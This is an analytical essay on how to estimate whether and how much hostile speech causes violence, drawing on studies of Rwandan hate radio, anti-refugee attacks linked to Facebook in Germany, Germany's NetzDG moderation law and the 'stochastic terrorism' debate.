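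Observing a single attack hardly helps in estimating the probability. If one of 3,000 observed statements led to an attack, the 95% range for the probability runs from roughly one in 120,000 to one in 540. Two people could reasonably reach estimates from the same evidence that differ by a factor of 200.

The 0.1% upper bound on the probability reflects the size of the sample, not the content of the statements, so an official cannot use it to show that the speech is dangerous. A sample of 3,000 soup recipes that led to no attacks would give the same bound. Any belief that hostile pamphlets are more dangerous than recipes needs some other basis.

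The total number of attacks often gives a tighter limit. In the country with ten attackers and 100,000 people who posted the claim, the average P could not have been much above 0.01%, even if the claim had caused every attack. The number of attackers might have been low that year by chance, but if the expected number were above 17, there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing ten or fewer. Allowing for chance in this way raises the limit only to 0.017%, about a sixth of the limit the researchers could establish by following 3,000 statements. This limit applies to the average post, and a few posts could still be much more dangerous.

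### Hostile speech that follows violence

If hostile posts and violent acts rise and fall together, the posts may be causing the violence, the violence may be causing the posts, or an event such as an election or a bombing may be causing both.

*Hate in Word and Deed* (Wiedlitzka, Prati and colleagues, 2023) examined whether online hostility to Muslims in Britain came before or after offline hostility. The researchers counted 159,309 anti-Islamic tweets sent from the United Kingdom over 53 weeks in 2016 and 2017. For the same weeks, London's Metropolitan Police had recorded 1,246 Islamophobic crimes and 1,239 incidents, such as verbal abuse, that fell short of a crime. The researchers used a Granger test, a method from economics, to check whether tweets from the previous three weeks improved a forecast of offline hate beyond what earlier offline hate already predicted, and whether the reverse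 was true.

Earlier tweets did not significantly improve the forecast of crimes or incidents. If there were no relationship, chance would produce results at least as strong about 35% of the time. Earlier incidents and crimes did improve the forecast of tweets, and the corresponding figures were about 0.9% and 1.4%. Wiedlitzka and colleagues suggest that news of an attack on Muslims stirs up people who already dislike Muslims and makes more hostility seem permissible, which they call compound retaliation.

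This is decent evidence that violence leads to hostile speech, but much weaker evidence that hostile speech does not lead to violence. The police recorded about 23 crimes a week, and a count of that size varies by about five from week to week by chance alone. If a surge of tweets caused one extra crime, a year of weekly totals would be very unlikely to reveal it. The strongest response of tweets to offline hate also came within the same week, and weekly totals cannot show which came first. The researchers included the three previous weeks in their model, although three of the four standard criteria favoured including none, because a model without earlier weeks cannot estimate their effect.

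By contrast, Williams and colleagues found in 2020 that tweets hostile to people's race or religion were associated with more offline hate crime in London over eight months of 2013 and 2014. Wiedlitzka and colleagues object that the data are old and cover a short period, although their own data cover only about four months more.

*Triggered* (De Kock and Hovy, 2026) found more evidence that attacks provoke speech. It examined how three online forums responded to 36 events, mostly far-right or misogynistic attacks. On Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, activity changed significantly after nine of them. The biggest change followed a shooting in Oakland, California, after which the number of people posting each day rose by 41%. But activity on Reddit's ordinary news forum also changed after nine events, and the number of people posting there rose by 129% after the same shooting. Much of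 the extra activity on Stormfront may therefore have been the normal reaction to a big news story. On a forum for incels, men who blame women for their lack of sexual partners, activity changed significantly after one event. With 36 events, one or two would be expected to pass a conventional 5% threshold by chance.

De Kock and Hovy also warn that a Granger test can show that one thing precedes another, but not that it causes it. People pick up their umbrellas before it rains, so picking up umbrellas would pass the test even though it doesn't cause rain. In their data, extra news coverage of Donald Trump and Kamala Harris tended to precede more posts per user on Stormfront. If an election campaign both increased hostile posts and made some people violent, the posts could predict attacks without causing them.

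Aziani and colleagues looked for a link between conspiracy theories and hate crime in Michigan. They recorded how often people in the state searched Google for each of 36 terms connected with such theories, week by week from 2015 to 2019. They then trained a neural network to forecast the weekly number of hate crimes, which averaged between seven and eight. One version used only past crime figures and the season. Each of the others also used searches for one term, from the same week, from one to three weeks earlier, or from a week later to check whether hate crimes affected searches.

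For 28 of the 36 terms, including "white genocide" and "Pizzagate", the searches never improved the forecast. Searches for the other eight reduced the average error by 0.33% to 6.42%. Searches for the Great Replacement reduced it most, with a delay of three weeks. The original forecasts were off by about 2.4 crimes a week, so even this reduced the error by only about a sixth of a crime a week.

Some of the eight are doubtful too. Searches for two of the terms improved the forecast only when the researchers matched them with earlier crimes, which suggests that the crimes came first. The researchers also retrained the network on randomly shuffled searches, which contain no information about timing. One shuffled series, for the false claim that Barack Obama was born in Kenya, lowered the error by nearly 4%, more than all but one of the genuine series did. Luck could therefore account for most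 of the positive results. The researchers tried 180 combinations of term and delay, and only 15 beat the original forecast.

Aziani and colleagues point out that the political climate might drive both searches and crimes, and they do not claim to have found a cause. Searches are also a poor measure of speech. Someone who looks up the Rothschilds may believe that the family controls the world's banks, want to refute the idea, or be interested in the family's wine. Even so, the researchers recommend that governments and platforms focus on countering the theories with the strongest links to hate crime. A gain of a sixth of a crime in a forecast seems a weak basis for that recommendation, and it does not provide an estimate of P for any statement.

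### The dispute over "stochastic terrorism"

People who blame public rhetoric for attacks by strangers often call it stochastic terrorism, where "stochastic" means governed by chance. Gordon Woo, who modelled catastrophes for the insurance industry, used the phrase in 2002 when he was trying to quantify the risk of terrorism. The entry *Stochastic terrorism* on Kris Yotam's wiki describes this early sense as a probabilistic approach to measuring the risk of an attack. This sense did not involve blaming anyone, because an insurer needs to know how many attacks to expect but not whose speeches the attackers had heard.

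A 2011 blog post popularised a different meaning of "stochastic terrorism". Popula's *four notes on stochastic terrorism* (2019) quotes the definition: using mass communications to stir up lone attackers to commit acts that are "statistically predictable but individually unpredictable". In this sense, the terrorist is the speaker. According to Popula, some people have since stretched the term to cover almost any public demonisation of a person or group.

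Violence is nearly always "individually unpredictable," because hardly anyone can tell which listener will turn violent. Calling it "statistically predictable" is a much bigger claim, and whether it is true depends on P. If 100,000 people hear a speech and each one's chance of attacking rises by 0.002 percentage points, the chance of at least one extra attack is 86%. If the rise is 0.00002 percentage points, the chance is 2%, which is too low to call an attack predictable. Violence can also be predictable without being attributable to the speech. For example, an insurer might correctly forecast ten attacks a year in a country where speeches cause none of them.

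*Stochastic Terrorism and the Authoritarian Mindset* (2024) defends the concept of stochastic terrorism using the example of the murder of Thomas Becket, Archbishop of Canterbury, in 1170. After King Henry II raged about Becket in front of his court, four knights travelled to Canterbury to arrest Becket and killed him when he refused to come. There is no credible evidence that Henry ordered any violence, but the article argues that his words made the murder much more likely.

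This is the right comparison, and its conclusion is easy to accept in Becket's case. But the probability of violence, P, was high for Henry's outburst because he was speaking to a small group of armed men whose fortunes depended on pleasing him, whereas a television host speaks to millions of strangers who owe him nothing. Few people deny that words can cause violence without an order, as they did in Becket's murder, but that one case gives little idea of how often broadcasts do.

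James Angove (2024), in *Stochastic terrorism*, thinks that other writers have paid too little attention to lies and deceit, and that a definition of the concept should consider whether the rhetoric is true, false or misleading. That would help protect a journalist whose accurate report enrages somebody. However, the truth of the rhetoric bears more on the value of the speech than on P, since a true accusation can provoke an attacker as easily as a false one.

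The essayist Scott Alexander would rather drop the concept of stochastic terrorism. *Against "Stochastic Terrorism"*, which the Astral Codex Ten Podcast released in August 2026, lists eight cases from across the political spectrum that fit the concept equally well. For example, opponents of Donald Trump said that he would destroy democracy, and several people tried to kill him. Critics called the police racist, and some people murdered police officers. The pro-life movement describes abortion as murder, and activists have assassinated doctors. AI safety activists said that the AI built by Sam Altman's company could destroy humanity, and a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house. Almost nobody wants to forbid criticism of all these targets, so Alexander concludes that people mostly use the term against speech they already dislike. He adds that calling a critic a terrorist might itself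 get the critic killed.

The list works very well against people who use the term as an accusation, but less well as an argument about causes, because all eight kinds of criticism may have made violence a little more likely. Someone who reasons by expected value can accept this and still leave all eight unrestricted, since P is only one variable in the formula and a ban on criticising the police or a president would suppress a great deal of valuable speech. Alexander's cases do refute the inference that a speaker who raised the risk of an attack is to blame for it.

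Some of Alexander's readers raised the harder case of the Nuremberg Files, a website that published private identifying information about abortion providers. One Astral Codex Ten reader recalls that it circulated on message boards where people said killing such providers would be virtuous. P is plausibly much higher for this site than for the opinion that abortion is murder, because the site helps a potential attacker find a victim. This category of speech is also far smaller, so a rule against it would suppress much less.

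In *Dismantling "Stochastic Terrorism"*, a reply to Alexander, elevin11 agrees that the term is broken when people use it to trace isolated crimes back to mainstream debate, but thinks society should ostracise anyone who openly endorses violence, while the law leaves them alone. Ostracism would require evidence of a literal threat or an overt call to violence, not a supposed hidden meaning. This avoids the need to estimate P case by case, but it assumes that open endorsement is more dangerous than hints. That assumption is plausible, though the essay supports it mainly by analogy with the Ku Klux Klan.

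There is little research on these questions. Duck of Minerva's *On religious dialogue and "stochastic terrorism"* observes that academics seem to find the idea of stochastic terrorism plausible, although few have tested it. The post also argues that the usual definition of the term would cover the New York politician Zohran Mamdani's criticism of Israel, because he must know some extremists blame Jews for what Israel does. A definition that broad covers much of ordinary political speech, for which the average probability of leading to violence must be tiny.

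### Deciding when P is only a range

An honest official will usually end up with a range for P. In the example of the town's newsletter, a ban does 5 units of harm, the attack would do 784 units of discounted harm, and the break-even probability is 0.64%. If the evidence leaves P anywhere from 0.1% to 2%, the expected harm from the attack is between 0.8 and 15.7 units. A ban would therefore do 4.2 units more harm than it prevents at the low end of the range, while allowing the newsletter would do 10.7 units more harm than banning it at the high end.

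If the town can say how likely each estimate of P is to be right, it needs only their weighted average, because expected harm rises in proportion to P. With these two estimates, it should ban the newsletter if it thinks the higher one has more than about a 28% chance of being right. But it is hard to see how a council could defend 28% over 10% or 50%, and each side would be tempted to pick the number that supports the answer it wants.

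When the evidence is this thin, the outcome depends largely on who bears the burden of proof. If the council must show that P is above 0.64%, the newsletter can keep publishing. If the editors must show that P is below that, they need the 470 comparable newsletters and five years, so they will lose. American law mostly puts the burden on the government, since the incitement test requires it to show that lawless action was likely. Schauer observes that the answers courts and legislatures give to such causal questions have shaped First Amendment doctrine.

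People who would put the burden on the speaker can appeal to the precautionary principle from environmental law. Technology Liberation Front quotes the legal scholar Cass Sunstein as saying that regulators should act against potential harms "even if causal chains are unclear" and the harm may never happen. This is attractive when an unnecessary precaution does little harm, such as a ban on a doubtful food colouring that turns out to be safe.

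Daniel Himebaugh, in *Precaution or Causation?*, objects that the precautionary principle does not tell us which values to protect. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Problems with Precaution* goes further and calls the principle, taken literally, "either wholly arbitrary or incoherent". Both are about the environment and public policy generally, but the objection is at least as strong for speech. Banning a newsletter, for example, also has uncertain and possibly terrible effects. It might frighten lawful critics into silence, or convince the newsletter's readers that violence is their only option. Caution could therefore lead an official to ban the newsletter or to permit it, depending on whether the official worries more about its readers or about the effects of a ban.

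Trying to avoid the worst case can also support either choice. If the town compares the 15.7 units it might lose by allowing the newsletter with the 5 it would lose by banning it, it will choose the ban. But 2 of those 5 units are for official mistakes (E), which nobody has measured any better than P. If E could be as high as 20, the worst case for the ban is 23 units, and the same rule favours allowing the newsletter.

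To choose between these fears, the town needs some reason to think one kind of mistake is worse. One argument for restriction is that a council can repeal a ban but cannot reverse a death. This is a serious point, though repeal becomes less likely once the people who would have campaigned for it have lost their newsletter. One argument for allowing the newsletter is that the town may learn something about how dangerous it is, which it could not do under a ban. That argument is strongest where violence is fairly common, because where attacks are rare, one town with one newsletter could wait for centuries without learning whether P was above 0.64%.

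## Measured effects of speech on violence

Researchers can't broadcast calls to murder as an experiment, so they measure attributable violence through natural experiments, in which an accident, such as the position of a hill or a broken cable, determines who hears the speech. If the accident is unrelated to how violent people already were, a later difference in violence between those who heard the speech and those who didn't is probably an effect of the speech. Such studies are rare because they require both a suitable accident and a lot of violence.

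### Hills and hate radio in Rwanda

The best-known natural experiment comes from the Rwandan genocide of 1994, in which members of the Hutu majority killed at least 500,000 people from the Tutsi minority in about a hundred days. The year before, Hutu extremists had founded a radio station, Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), which became very popular. During the genocide its broadcasters called for the extermination of the Tutsi, referred to them as cockroaches, and made clear that the authorities would not punish anyone for killing them.

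Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, estimated how many people took part in the violence because of RTLM. The station's founders had probably put its two transmitters where they expected the most receptive audience, so a simple comparison of places with good and bad reception could have been misleading. He therefore compared villages within the same commune, a district of about ten villages, and adjusted for each village's altitude, ruggedness and distance from the transmitter. The remaining differences in reception depended mostly on whether a hill happened to block the signal. None of the other village characteristics he checked varied with reception, which suggests that these remaining differences were effectively random.

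Yanagizawa-Drott measured violence by the number of people each village's court later prosecuted. Across the country, the courts prosecuted about 77,000 people for organised violence, mostly as members of local militias, and about 433,000 for killings and assaults committed as ordinary citizens. Villages with full reception had 62% to 69% more prosecutions than villages with none. However, the signal reached only about a fifth of the average village, so the national effect was much smaller. He attributed about 51,000 participants, or 9.9% of the total, to the station.

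Yanagizawa-Drott attributed 29% of militia participation in the violence to RTLM, but only 6.5% of participation by ordinary citizens. Most of the extra militia members came from villages within ten kilometres of places with good reception, rather than from those places themselves. He suggests that the broadcasts won over some militiamen, who then recruited others nearby. He found no such spillover among ordinary citizens. Reception of Radio Rwanda, the far less extreme state station, had no detectable effect on violence, so the results are probably not due to radio in general.

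The estimate of 51,000 participants is uncertain. More than half of them are ordinary citizens, for whom the effect was statistically significant only at the 10% level. The estimate for militia spillovers is also very imprecise, since its 95% range extends down to about a quarter of the central figure. Yanagizawa-Drott estimates about 50,000 deaths, but only by assuming that deaths were proportional to prosecutions, which he admits is speculative.

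### Reception and listening

Yanagizawa-Drott had data on where people could receive RTLM, but not on who listened. Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, argues that reception is a poor guide to listening. Rural people in Zambia and Kenya often carried radios to the fields or listened together in bars and markets, and Rwandans seem to have had similar habits. Much of Rwanda's farmland is on slopes, where reception is better than in the valleys. One militia member spent his mornings listening to the radio on the roof of his shop, then told people what he had heard. In the 1991 census, 34% of households owned a radio, although by Yanagizawa-Drott's measure only 19.8% of the population had reception.

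This is a good reason to distrust the exact figures, but it does not show that they are too high. If people in villages without reception heard RTLM anyway, those villages had more exposure than Yanagizawa-Drott assumed, and the comparison would understate the station's influence. The error would exaggerate the effect only if it was related to violence in some other way. Danning suggests that terrain may have affected both predicted reception and where people chose to live, but he does not show that this inflated the estimate.

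He also tested whether reception helps predict violence. He repeatedly fitted Yanagizawa-Drott's model to three-quarters of the villages and used it to forecast the rest. The model correctly identified which of two randomly chosen villages had more participants 64.4% of the time with the information on reception and 64.5% of the time without it.

Danning takes this as a sign that something is wrong with the measure, though a real cause can easily have too small an effect to improve a forecast. In the original study, a typical difference in reception between villages was associated with about 12% more prosecutions. Prosecutions varied far more than that for other reasons, and some villages had none while the average was over 300. Danning's test does show that a map of RTLM's signal would have been little help in predicting which villages would see the worst violence.

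A 2017 study by Hollie Nyseth Brehm compared whole Rwandan communes and found no significant link between radio reception and killing. Comparing whole communes loses most of the chance variation in reception that hills create between nearby places, because differences between communes depend heavily on where the station's founders put the transmitters.

### Radio as one part of a genocide

In *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, the political scientist Scott Straus had already challenged the popular belief that RTLM drove the genocide. He points out that most of the killing took place in April and early May 1994, whereas most of the surviving inflammatory broadcasts date from mid-May or later. The judgment of the international tribunal that convicted the station's founders lists about ten cases in which RTLM named a person or place and an attack followed. Straus notes that even if the true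 number was 200, that would be a tiny share of the attacks.

Straus also surveyed 210 convicted perpetrators in 15 prisons. About 85% of those who answered said the radio had not led them to take part, and nobody named it as the main reason. Most said that officials, local leaders or groups of violent men had recruited them face to face. The minority who said the radio had incited them tended to have committed more violence and were more likely to have led others. He concludes that the broadcasts had "marginal and conditional effects", mainly by strengthening hardliners who were already organising the killing.

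Convicted killers are not ideal witnesses, but few of them blamed the radio, even though it would have been a convenient excuse.

These findings fit Yanagizawa-Drott's better than one might expect. Suppose a broadcast persuades one militia leader, who then goes from house to house and recruits twenty men. Each of the twenty can truthfully say that a neighbour recruited him, not the radio, although none would have joined without the broadcast. The survey would therefore miss most of the spillover. An effect of 10% is also compatible with radio not being the main cause. The two do disagree about the station's range. Straus relied partly on a technician's testimony that the transmitter on Mount Muhe, in the west, was weaker than the 100-watt one in the capital, while Yanagizawa-Drott puts it at 1,000 watts.

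Straus's claim about context is harder to test. He thinks the broadcasts mattered because they came during a civil war, after the president's assassination, from a station that spoke for the people with the guns. Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II* (2011), discussing an early draft of the hills study, pointed out that an estimate of the average effect cannot disprove this. Every village in the data was in a country where a genocide was under way, so comparing them shows what RTLM added to the genocide, but not what the same words would have done in Rwanda in peacetime. Straus's article reappeared in a book as *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2019), with its main conclusion unchanged.

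### Facebook and attacks on refugees in Germany

In Rwanda, a Hutu who refused to join in the killing risked being treated as an accomplice of the enemy. Germany punished people who attacked refugees in 2015 and 2016, so evidence from there is more relevant to most decisions about restricting speech than evidence from Rwanda. About a million refugees arrived in Germany in those two years. *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (Müller and Schwarz, 2019), a draft of a study published two years later, uses records of 3,335 incidents against them. Two-thirds of the incidents involved damage to refugee homes, and the records also include 534 assaults and 225 cases of arson.

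Müller and Schwarz estimated the level of hostility online by counting posts that mentioned refugees on the Facebook page of Alternative for Germany (AfD), an anti-immigration party. They measured each municipality's exposure by counting the local people who had been active on that page. Between weeks with few such posts and weeks with many, attacks rose more in heavily exposed municipalities than in less exposed ones, and the difference was about 35% of the average attack rate. The average municipality had one incident roughly every three years, so this amounts to one extra incident in about eight years of weeks with many posts.

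To check whether Facebook was causing attacks, Müller and Schwarz examined 313 cases in which a municipality had a severe internet outage in a given week, and eight weeks in which Facebook had major problems throughout Germany. The link between posts and attacks disappeared in both. If the posts had merely been a reaction to attacks, an outage should have reduced the posts but not the attacks.

This is a clever test, but the internet outages provide very little data. At the average rate, one would expect only about two attacks in 313 municipality-weeks, and there would be none by chance about one time in eight. To check for luck, Müller and Schwarz assigned 313 imaginary outages at random, 500 times over, and the real outages gave a stronger result than 97% of the imaginary sets. They also tried a broader measure that covered more than 1,200 municipality-weeks, where about eight attacks would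 be expected, which is better but still not many.

The eight Facebook outages cover far more attacks, because they affected the whole country. There were about 40% fewer attacks in those weeks. That drop seems too large, since a Facebook outage usually lasts hours and the other days of the week were presumably normal. With only eight weeks of data, something else may have kept attacks down in a few of them. The comparison between municipalities is more convincing because it controls for anything that affected all of Germany equally, but its basic version was significant only at the 10% level.

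Critics of an earlier draft, released in 2018, concentrated on how it measured Facebook use. Müller and Schwarz had no local figures, so they counted users of the German page for Nutella, the chocolate spread, because they assumed that people of all kinds like it. A blogger at Marginal Revolution endorsed the technology analyst Ben Thompson's view that this method was suspect in *Is Facebook causing anti-refugee attacks in Germany?* (2018). Schwarz told Euronews (2018) that they would have used municipal data if any had existed, and that the Nutella page was a valid substitute. But the data were sparse, since they could locate only about 22,000 of the page's users, or five per municipality. The 2019 draft uses the Nutella data mainly to check the results from the AfD page, which they broadly support.

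Other checks support a role for Facebook. Posts on the AfD page about Muslims, Jews or the European Union did not predict attacks on refugees, and the party's local share of the vote did not explain the pattern. The link between posts about refugees and attacks weakened when the Brexit referendum, Donald Trump's election or a football tournament distracted people. In the published version, Müller and Schwarz (2021) add that right-wing posts were narrower and more loaded than news reports. They think social media can push some people who are already hostile into violence, but not that it creates hatred "out of thin air". The evidence makes it fairly likely that social media has this effect on violence, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

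In "From Hashtag to Hate Crime", they reached a similar result for Twitter in the United States, using the fact that the service first caught on among people who attended a 2007 festival in Texas. Counties with more early users from the festival later had more Twitter users generally, and a larger rise in anti-Muslim hate crime as Trump rose to power. *A comment on "From Hashtag to Hate Crime"*, a recent replication by Akhtar, Hoang-Le and colleagues, confirmed the main findings and put the rise at 32% for each standard deviation (a typical difference between places) in Twitter use. The replication makes a mistake in the original calculations less likely, but it does not show whether the result would hold in another country or decade.

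### Why the same speech has different effects

The effect of a medium seems to depend heavily on what its audience already believes. In *Social Media and Xenophobia* (2019), Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues studied VKontakte, Russia's largest social network. Its founder had been a student in St Petersburg, and many early users were his fellow students and their friends at home. Cities that happened to send more students to his university in those years therefore had more users. Ethnic hate crime increased where VKontakte was more popular, but only in cities where nationalism had been strong beforehand. If people in well-connected cities were simply reporting more crimes, the increase should have appeared in the less nationalist cities too.

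Danning describes similar findings elsewhere. In the United States, the spread of broadband increased racial hate crime only in the more racist areas. In Nazi Germany, antisemitic radio propaganda increased denunciations of Jews in places with a history of antisemitism but reduced them in places without one. So P can be negative for some audiences even when the speech is vile, and a national average would hide this. Effects also varied with schooling. Yanagizawa-Drott found that RTLM had about half as much effect on total violence where the share of Hutu household heads with some primary schooling was six percentage points higher. He thinks this is because people who could read had access to less extreme newspapers.

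Speech can also help people who are already willing to attack someone find each other. In Russia the effect was larger for crimes with several perpetrators than for those with one, which fits the spillovers among Rwandan militias. Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2024), in *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, suggest that a German law on deleting hateful posts reduced attacks partly by making them harder to coordinate, without changing people's attitudes. If speech leads to violence mainly by helping attackers coordinate, a post giving the time and place for a gathering may be much more dangerous than an essay full of hatred.

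Violence can also increase with the share of people a broadcast reaches, but not always proportionally. In Rwanda, militia violence barely rose as reception increased from a low level, then rose sharply once most of a village could hear the station. The estimates at each level are imprecise, so this pattern may be partly noise. It is plausible, though, because men may be more willing to join a massacre when they know their neighbours have heard the same call.

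In *Does Movie Violence Increase Violent Crime?* (2009), Gordon Dahl and Stefano DellaVigna found that violent crime in the United States was lower on days when more people went to see violent films. For each additional million viewers, it fell by a little over 1% between 6 p.m. and midnight. Müller and Schwarz, who cite this study, attribute the fall to displacement, meaning that people watching a film are not doing something more dangerous. Crime also fell in the hours after midnight, probably because filmgoers had drunk less that evening.

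In laboratory experiments, violent films tend to make people more aggressive. These experiments measure the effect of the content, while crime figures also reflect what the audience would otherwise have been doing, so the two can differ without contradiction. The total effect is the relevant one for decisions about restricting speech. But Dahl and DellaVigna could measure it only over the following few weeks, so they could not rule out that years of violent films make people more violent. Their result also provides little evidence about propaganda, because thrillers don't contain calls to attack a particular group.

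### From a radio station to a single statement

These studies estimate the effect of a medium, or of a large volume of speech, on a population. An official judging one broadcast or post needs to know the effect of that item alone. The Rwandan data allow a rough estimate of this, but only with large assumptions.

Rwanda had 1,513 villages. If they averaged 4,850 people, as in Yanagizawa-Drott's sample, their total population was about 7.3 million. About 1.45 million of these people (19.8%) had RTLM reception. He attributes 51,000 additional participants to RTLM, or about one for every 28 people within range. Over a hundred days of genocide, that is about one for every 2,800 days that a person spent within range.

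This is a ratio, not the chance that a given listener would become a killer. Some of the 51,000 lived outside the station's range and joined because of spillovers. Counting only the direct effects leaves about 34,000 people, or one for every 43 within range. The population within range also includes children and Tutsi, whom the station was not trying to recruit. If Danning is right about how people listened, the audience was larger than 1.45 million and the effect of the broadcasts may have been larger too, so the direction of the error is unclear.

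Estimating the effect of a single statement requires guessing how many hostile statements RTLM broadcast during the genocide. Suppose there were 10,000 and each did the same amount of harm. Each statement would then account for about five participants, or one for every 285,000 people within range.

But the statements were surely not equally harmful. RTLM sometimes told listeners exactly where to find particular people, and even broadcast the number plates of cars in which people were trying to escape. Such announcements must have been far more dangerous than another insult. The effects of separate statements may also not be additive. If militia violence rose only once most of a village was hearing the same message, removing one statement might have changed nothing, even though silencing the whole station would have saved many people. The average of five participants per statement would then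 be wrong for every statement.

Applying the Rwandan ratio to a militant newsletter in a peaceful town would be a worse mistake, because RTLM spoke for a government that was organising mass murder, and listeners who refused to help could be killed themselves. The German figures come from a more ordinary setting, but they cannot be used to calculate a similar ratio. Müller and Schwarz used posts on the AfD page to gauge anti-refugee feeling across social media, so each post they counted stands for an unknown number of others on other pages.

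The tribunal's ten or so cases of attacks on people and places that RTLM had named are the closest thing to evidence about single statements. Estimating P from them would require knowing how many people the station named who were not attacked, and how many of the victims the militias would have found without its help.

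## How much violence a restriction prevents

Suppose somebody had jammed RTLM in April 1994. Even if Yanagizawa-Drott is right that about 51,000 people joined the genocide because of the station, jamming it would not necessarily have stopped all of them. Some might have heard the same message from newspapers or local officials, and others might have taken the silence as a sign that the enemy was close. The violence a restriction prevents is usually less than the violence the speech causes:

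violence prevented = attributable violence × share of the speech actually stopped − violence the restriction causes

If the town's newsletter ban stopped 80% of the circulation and P were 1%, it would avert about 6.3 of the 7.8 units of expected harm, which is still more than the 5 units of harm the ban causes. But if the ban has more than about a 0.16% chance of provoking a similar attack, the town should drop it.

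The estimate of the share of speech stopped also has to account for how dangerous that speech is. Suppose 100 people post equally often, but ten people's posts cause 80% of the violence. A ban that silences only the other 90 people stops 90% of the posts but only 20% of the violence.

### Germany's Network Enforcement Act

The best evidence on what a restriction prevents comes from the Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG), which Germany passed in 2017 after a wave of online hostility to refugees. The law required social media companies with more than two million registered users in Germany to remove posts that broke existing criminal law once users reported them. Penalties took effect in January 2018.

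Andres and Slivko (2021) explain in *Combating Online Hate Speech* that companies had 24 hours to remove clearly illegal posts and seven days to decide harder cases. Companies did not have to search for illegal posts, and the government could fine them for running a bad complaints system but not for a single wrong decision. Jiménez Durán and colleagues put the maximum fine at €50 million, while Andres and Slivko put it at €5 million. By September 2021, only one fine had taken legal effect, €5 million against Facebook for a faulty compliance report.

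Andres and Slivko estimated how much hateful speech the law stopped by comparing Twitter users who followed right-wing populist parties in Germany with similar users elsewhere, mostly in Austria. After the law took effect, the German users posted about 10% fewer hateful tweets of their own on migration and religion, or one fewer per user every two months. Jiménez Durán and colleagues used software that scores each tweet by roughly the share of people who would find it rude or disrespectful. The average score of tweets about refugees fell by 19% among previously the most toxic users and by 5% among followers of the AfD.

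These are modest reductions. Companies may also remove some posts too late to make a difference. *No Easy Way Out* (2023) cites research in which delayed removals on Facebook had little effect because users had already finished engaging with the posts.

To see whether violence fell too, Jiménez Durán and colleagues examined 10,080 incidents against refugees in 4,466 municipalities from 2016 to 2019. They expected the law to have the most effect where the largest share of residents had been active on the AfD's Facebook page. For each standard deviation of this exposure, incidents fell by 1% relative to less exposed places. Trends had been similar before the law. Places with more AfD voters had relatively more incidents after the law, which suggests that the fall was not simply due to right-wing areas calming down as the refugee crisis receded.

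The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The researchers converted the number of incidents to a scale that works like a logarithm when the numbers are large, so they read a coefficient of about 0.01 as a 1% reduction. But most municipalities had no incidents in most quarters. For numbers that small, the same coefficient means roughly 0.01 fewer incidents per quarter, or about 7% of the average of 0.14.

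The equation gives a rough check on these two readings. In Müller and Schwarz's earlier study, having one standard deviation more AfD Facebook users was associated with a 10% higher chance of an incident in a given week. If the law stopped a tenth of the hateful posts, it should have reduced incidents by about 1%. A 7% fall would be right only if the posts it stopped were much more dangerous than the average hateful post.

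That is possible if some of them helped attackers find each other. The fall was twice as large for incidents with several perpetrators as for those with one. However, the researchers could determine the number of perpetrators in only 9% of cases. Group attacks were more common among those cases, so the difference may partly reflect that there were more group attacks to prevent.

Jiménez Durán and colleagues found no sign that the law changed anybody's mind about refugees. They used a survey that questioned the same people in 2016 and 2018. Attitudes toward refugees did not improve more among people who used social media at least once a week than among those who used it less, and the same was true among AfD supporters. If the law did prevent attacks, it probably did so by hindering people who still wanted to carry them out.

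The researchers also compared Germany with other countries, counting all violent hate crimes and not just those against refugees. They weighted 21 other countries so that their average closely matched Germany's hate crime rate before the law. From 2018 to 2020, Germany had about 250 fewer violent hate crimes a year than this average predicted. The researchers then repeated the calculation as if each of the other countries had passed the law instead, and Germany's fall stood out the most. Germany would rank first by luck alone one time in 22, which gives a p-value of 0.045, the lowest possible with 22 countries.

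Lithuania made up 55% of the weighted average, which looks odd, but leaving it out did not change the result. A bigger worry is that any other cause of a fall in hate crime only in Germany in those years would look like an effect of the law. The homicide rate did not fall similarly, which counts against a general change in policing as the explanation.

Jiménez Durán and colleagues warn that their study "does not and cannot" assess all the costs and benefits of online censorship. They found that the law increased the number of people using Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and YouTube in Germany by 8.1%, relative to Amazon, Netflix and Wikipedia and to the same sites in other countries. They take this as a sign that most users like somewhat stricter moderation. But they had no measure of the harm to free expression offline. Germany fell from third in 2016 to seventeenth in 2020 in an index of freedom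 of expression based on experts' opinions, and the researchers do not know whether the law was responsible. In *Moderating Without Censuring*, Schwarz and Jiménez-Durán add that the long-term effects on self-censorship need more study and that similar laws might have different effects elsewhere.

Müller and Schwarz (2025), in *Online Hate Speech, Offline Harm, and the Case for Content Moderation*, recommend that governments base moderation on existing laws, as Germany did, to avoid creating new restrictions on speech. They also want the rules to be clear and narrow, because vague ones are expensive to follow and could entrench dominant companies. Since removing posts can distort a debate, they suggest that platforms might use language models to rewrite hateful posts in milder terms. This might preserve more of what people meant to say, but it might not prevent as much violence as removal.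 For example, a post that tells attackers where to meet would be just as useful to them in milder terms.

### Where banned speakers go

*Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) follows two forums that moved to their own websites after Reddit acted against them. Reddit banned r/Incels in November 2017, and in February 2020 it stopped most members of r/The_Donald, a forum for Trump supporters, from posting. Each forum's leaders organised its move. The researchers collected everything posted in the 120 days before and after.

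| Forum | Users before | Users after | Posts and comments before | Posts and comments after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The_Donald | 80,002 | 38,510 | 2.95 million | 2.67 million |
| Incels | 18,088 | 2,270 | 358,000 | 411,000 |

After the forums moved, The_Donald lost 52% of its users and Incels lost 87%. But the total number of posts and comments fell by only 10% on The_Donald and rose by 15% on Incels. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found that the moves significantly reduced daily posting on both forums, so the higher total for Incels probably reflects growth at other times.

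The "share of the speech actually stopped" could be measured by the fall in users or the fall in posts, and the two give very different results. Reddit's measures worked well if the main danger is that a forum recruits newcomers, since far fewer people joined after the move, but they achieved much less if the danger comes from a committed core who encourage each other. The people who moved had already been more active on Reddit than those who didn't. Posts on the new Trump site also became more toxic and more hostile towards Democrats and leftists, while the language on the Incels site showed little significant change.

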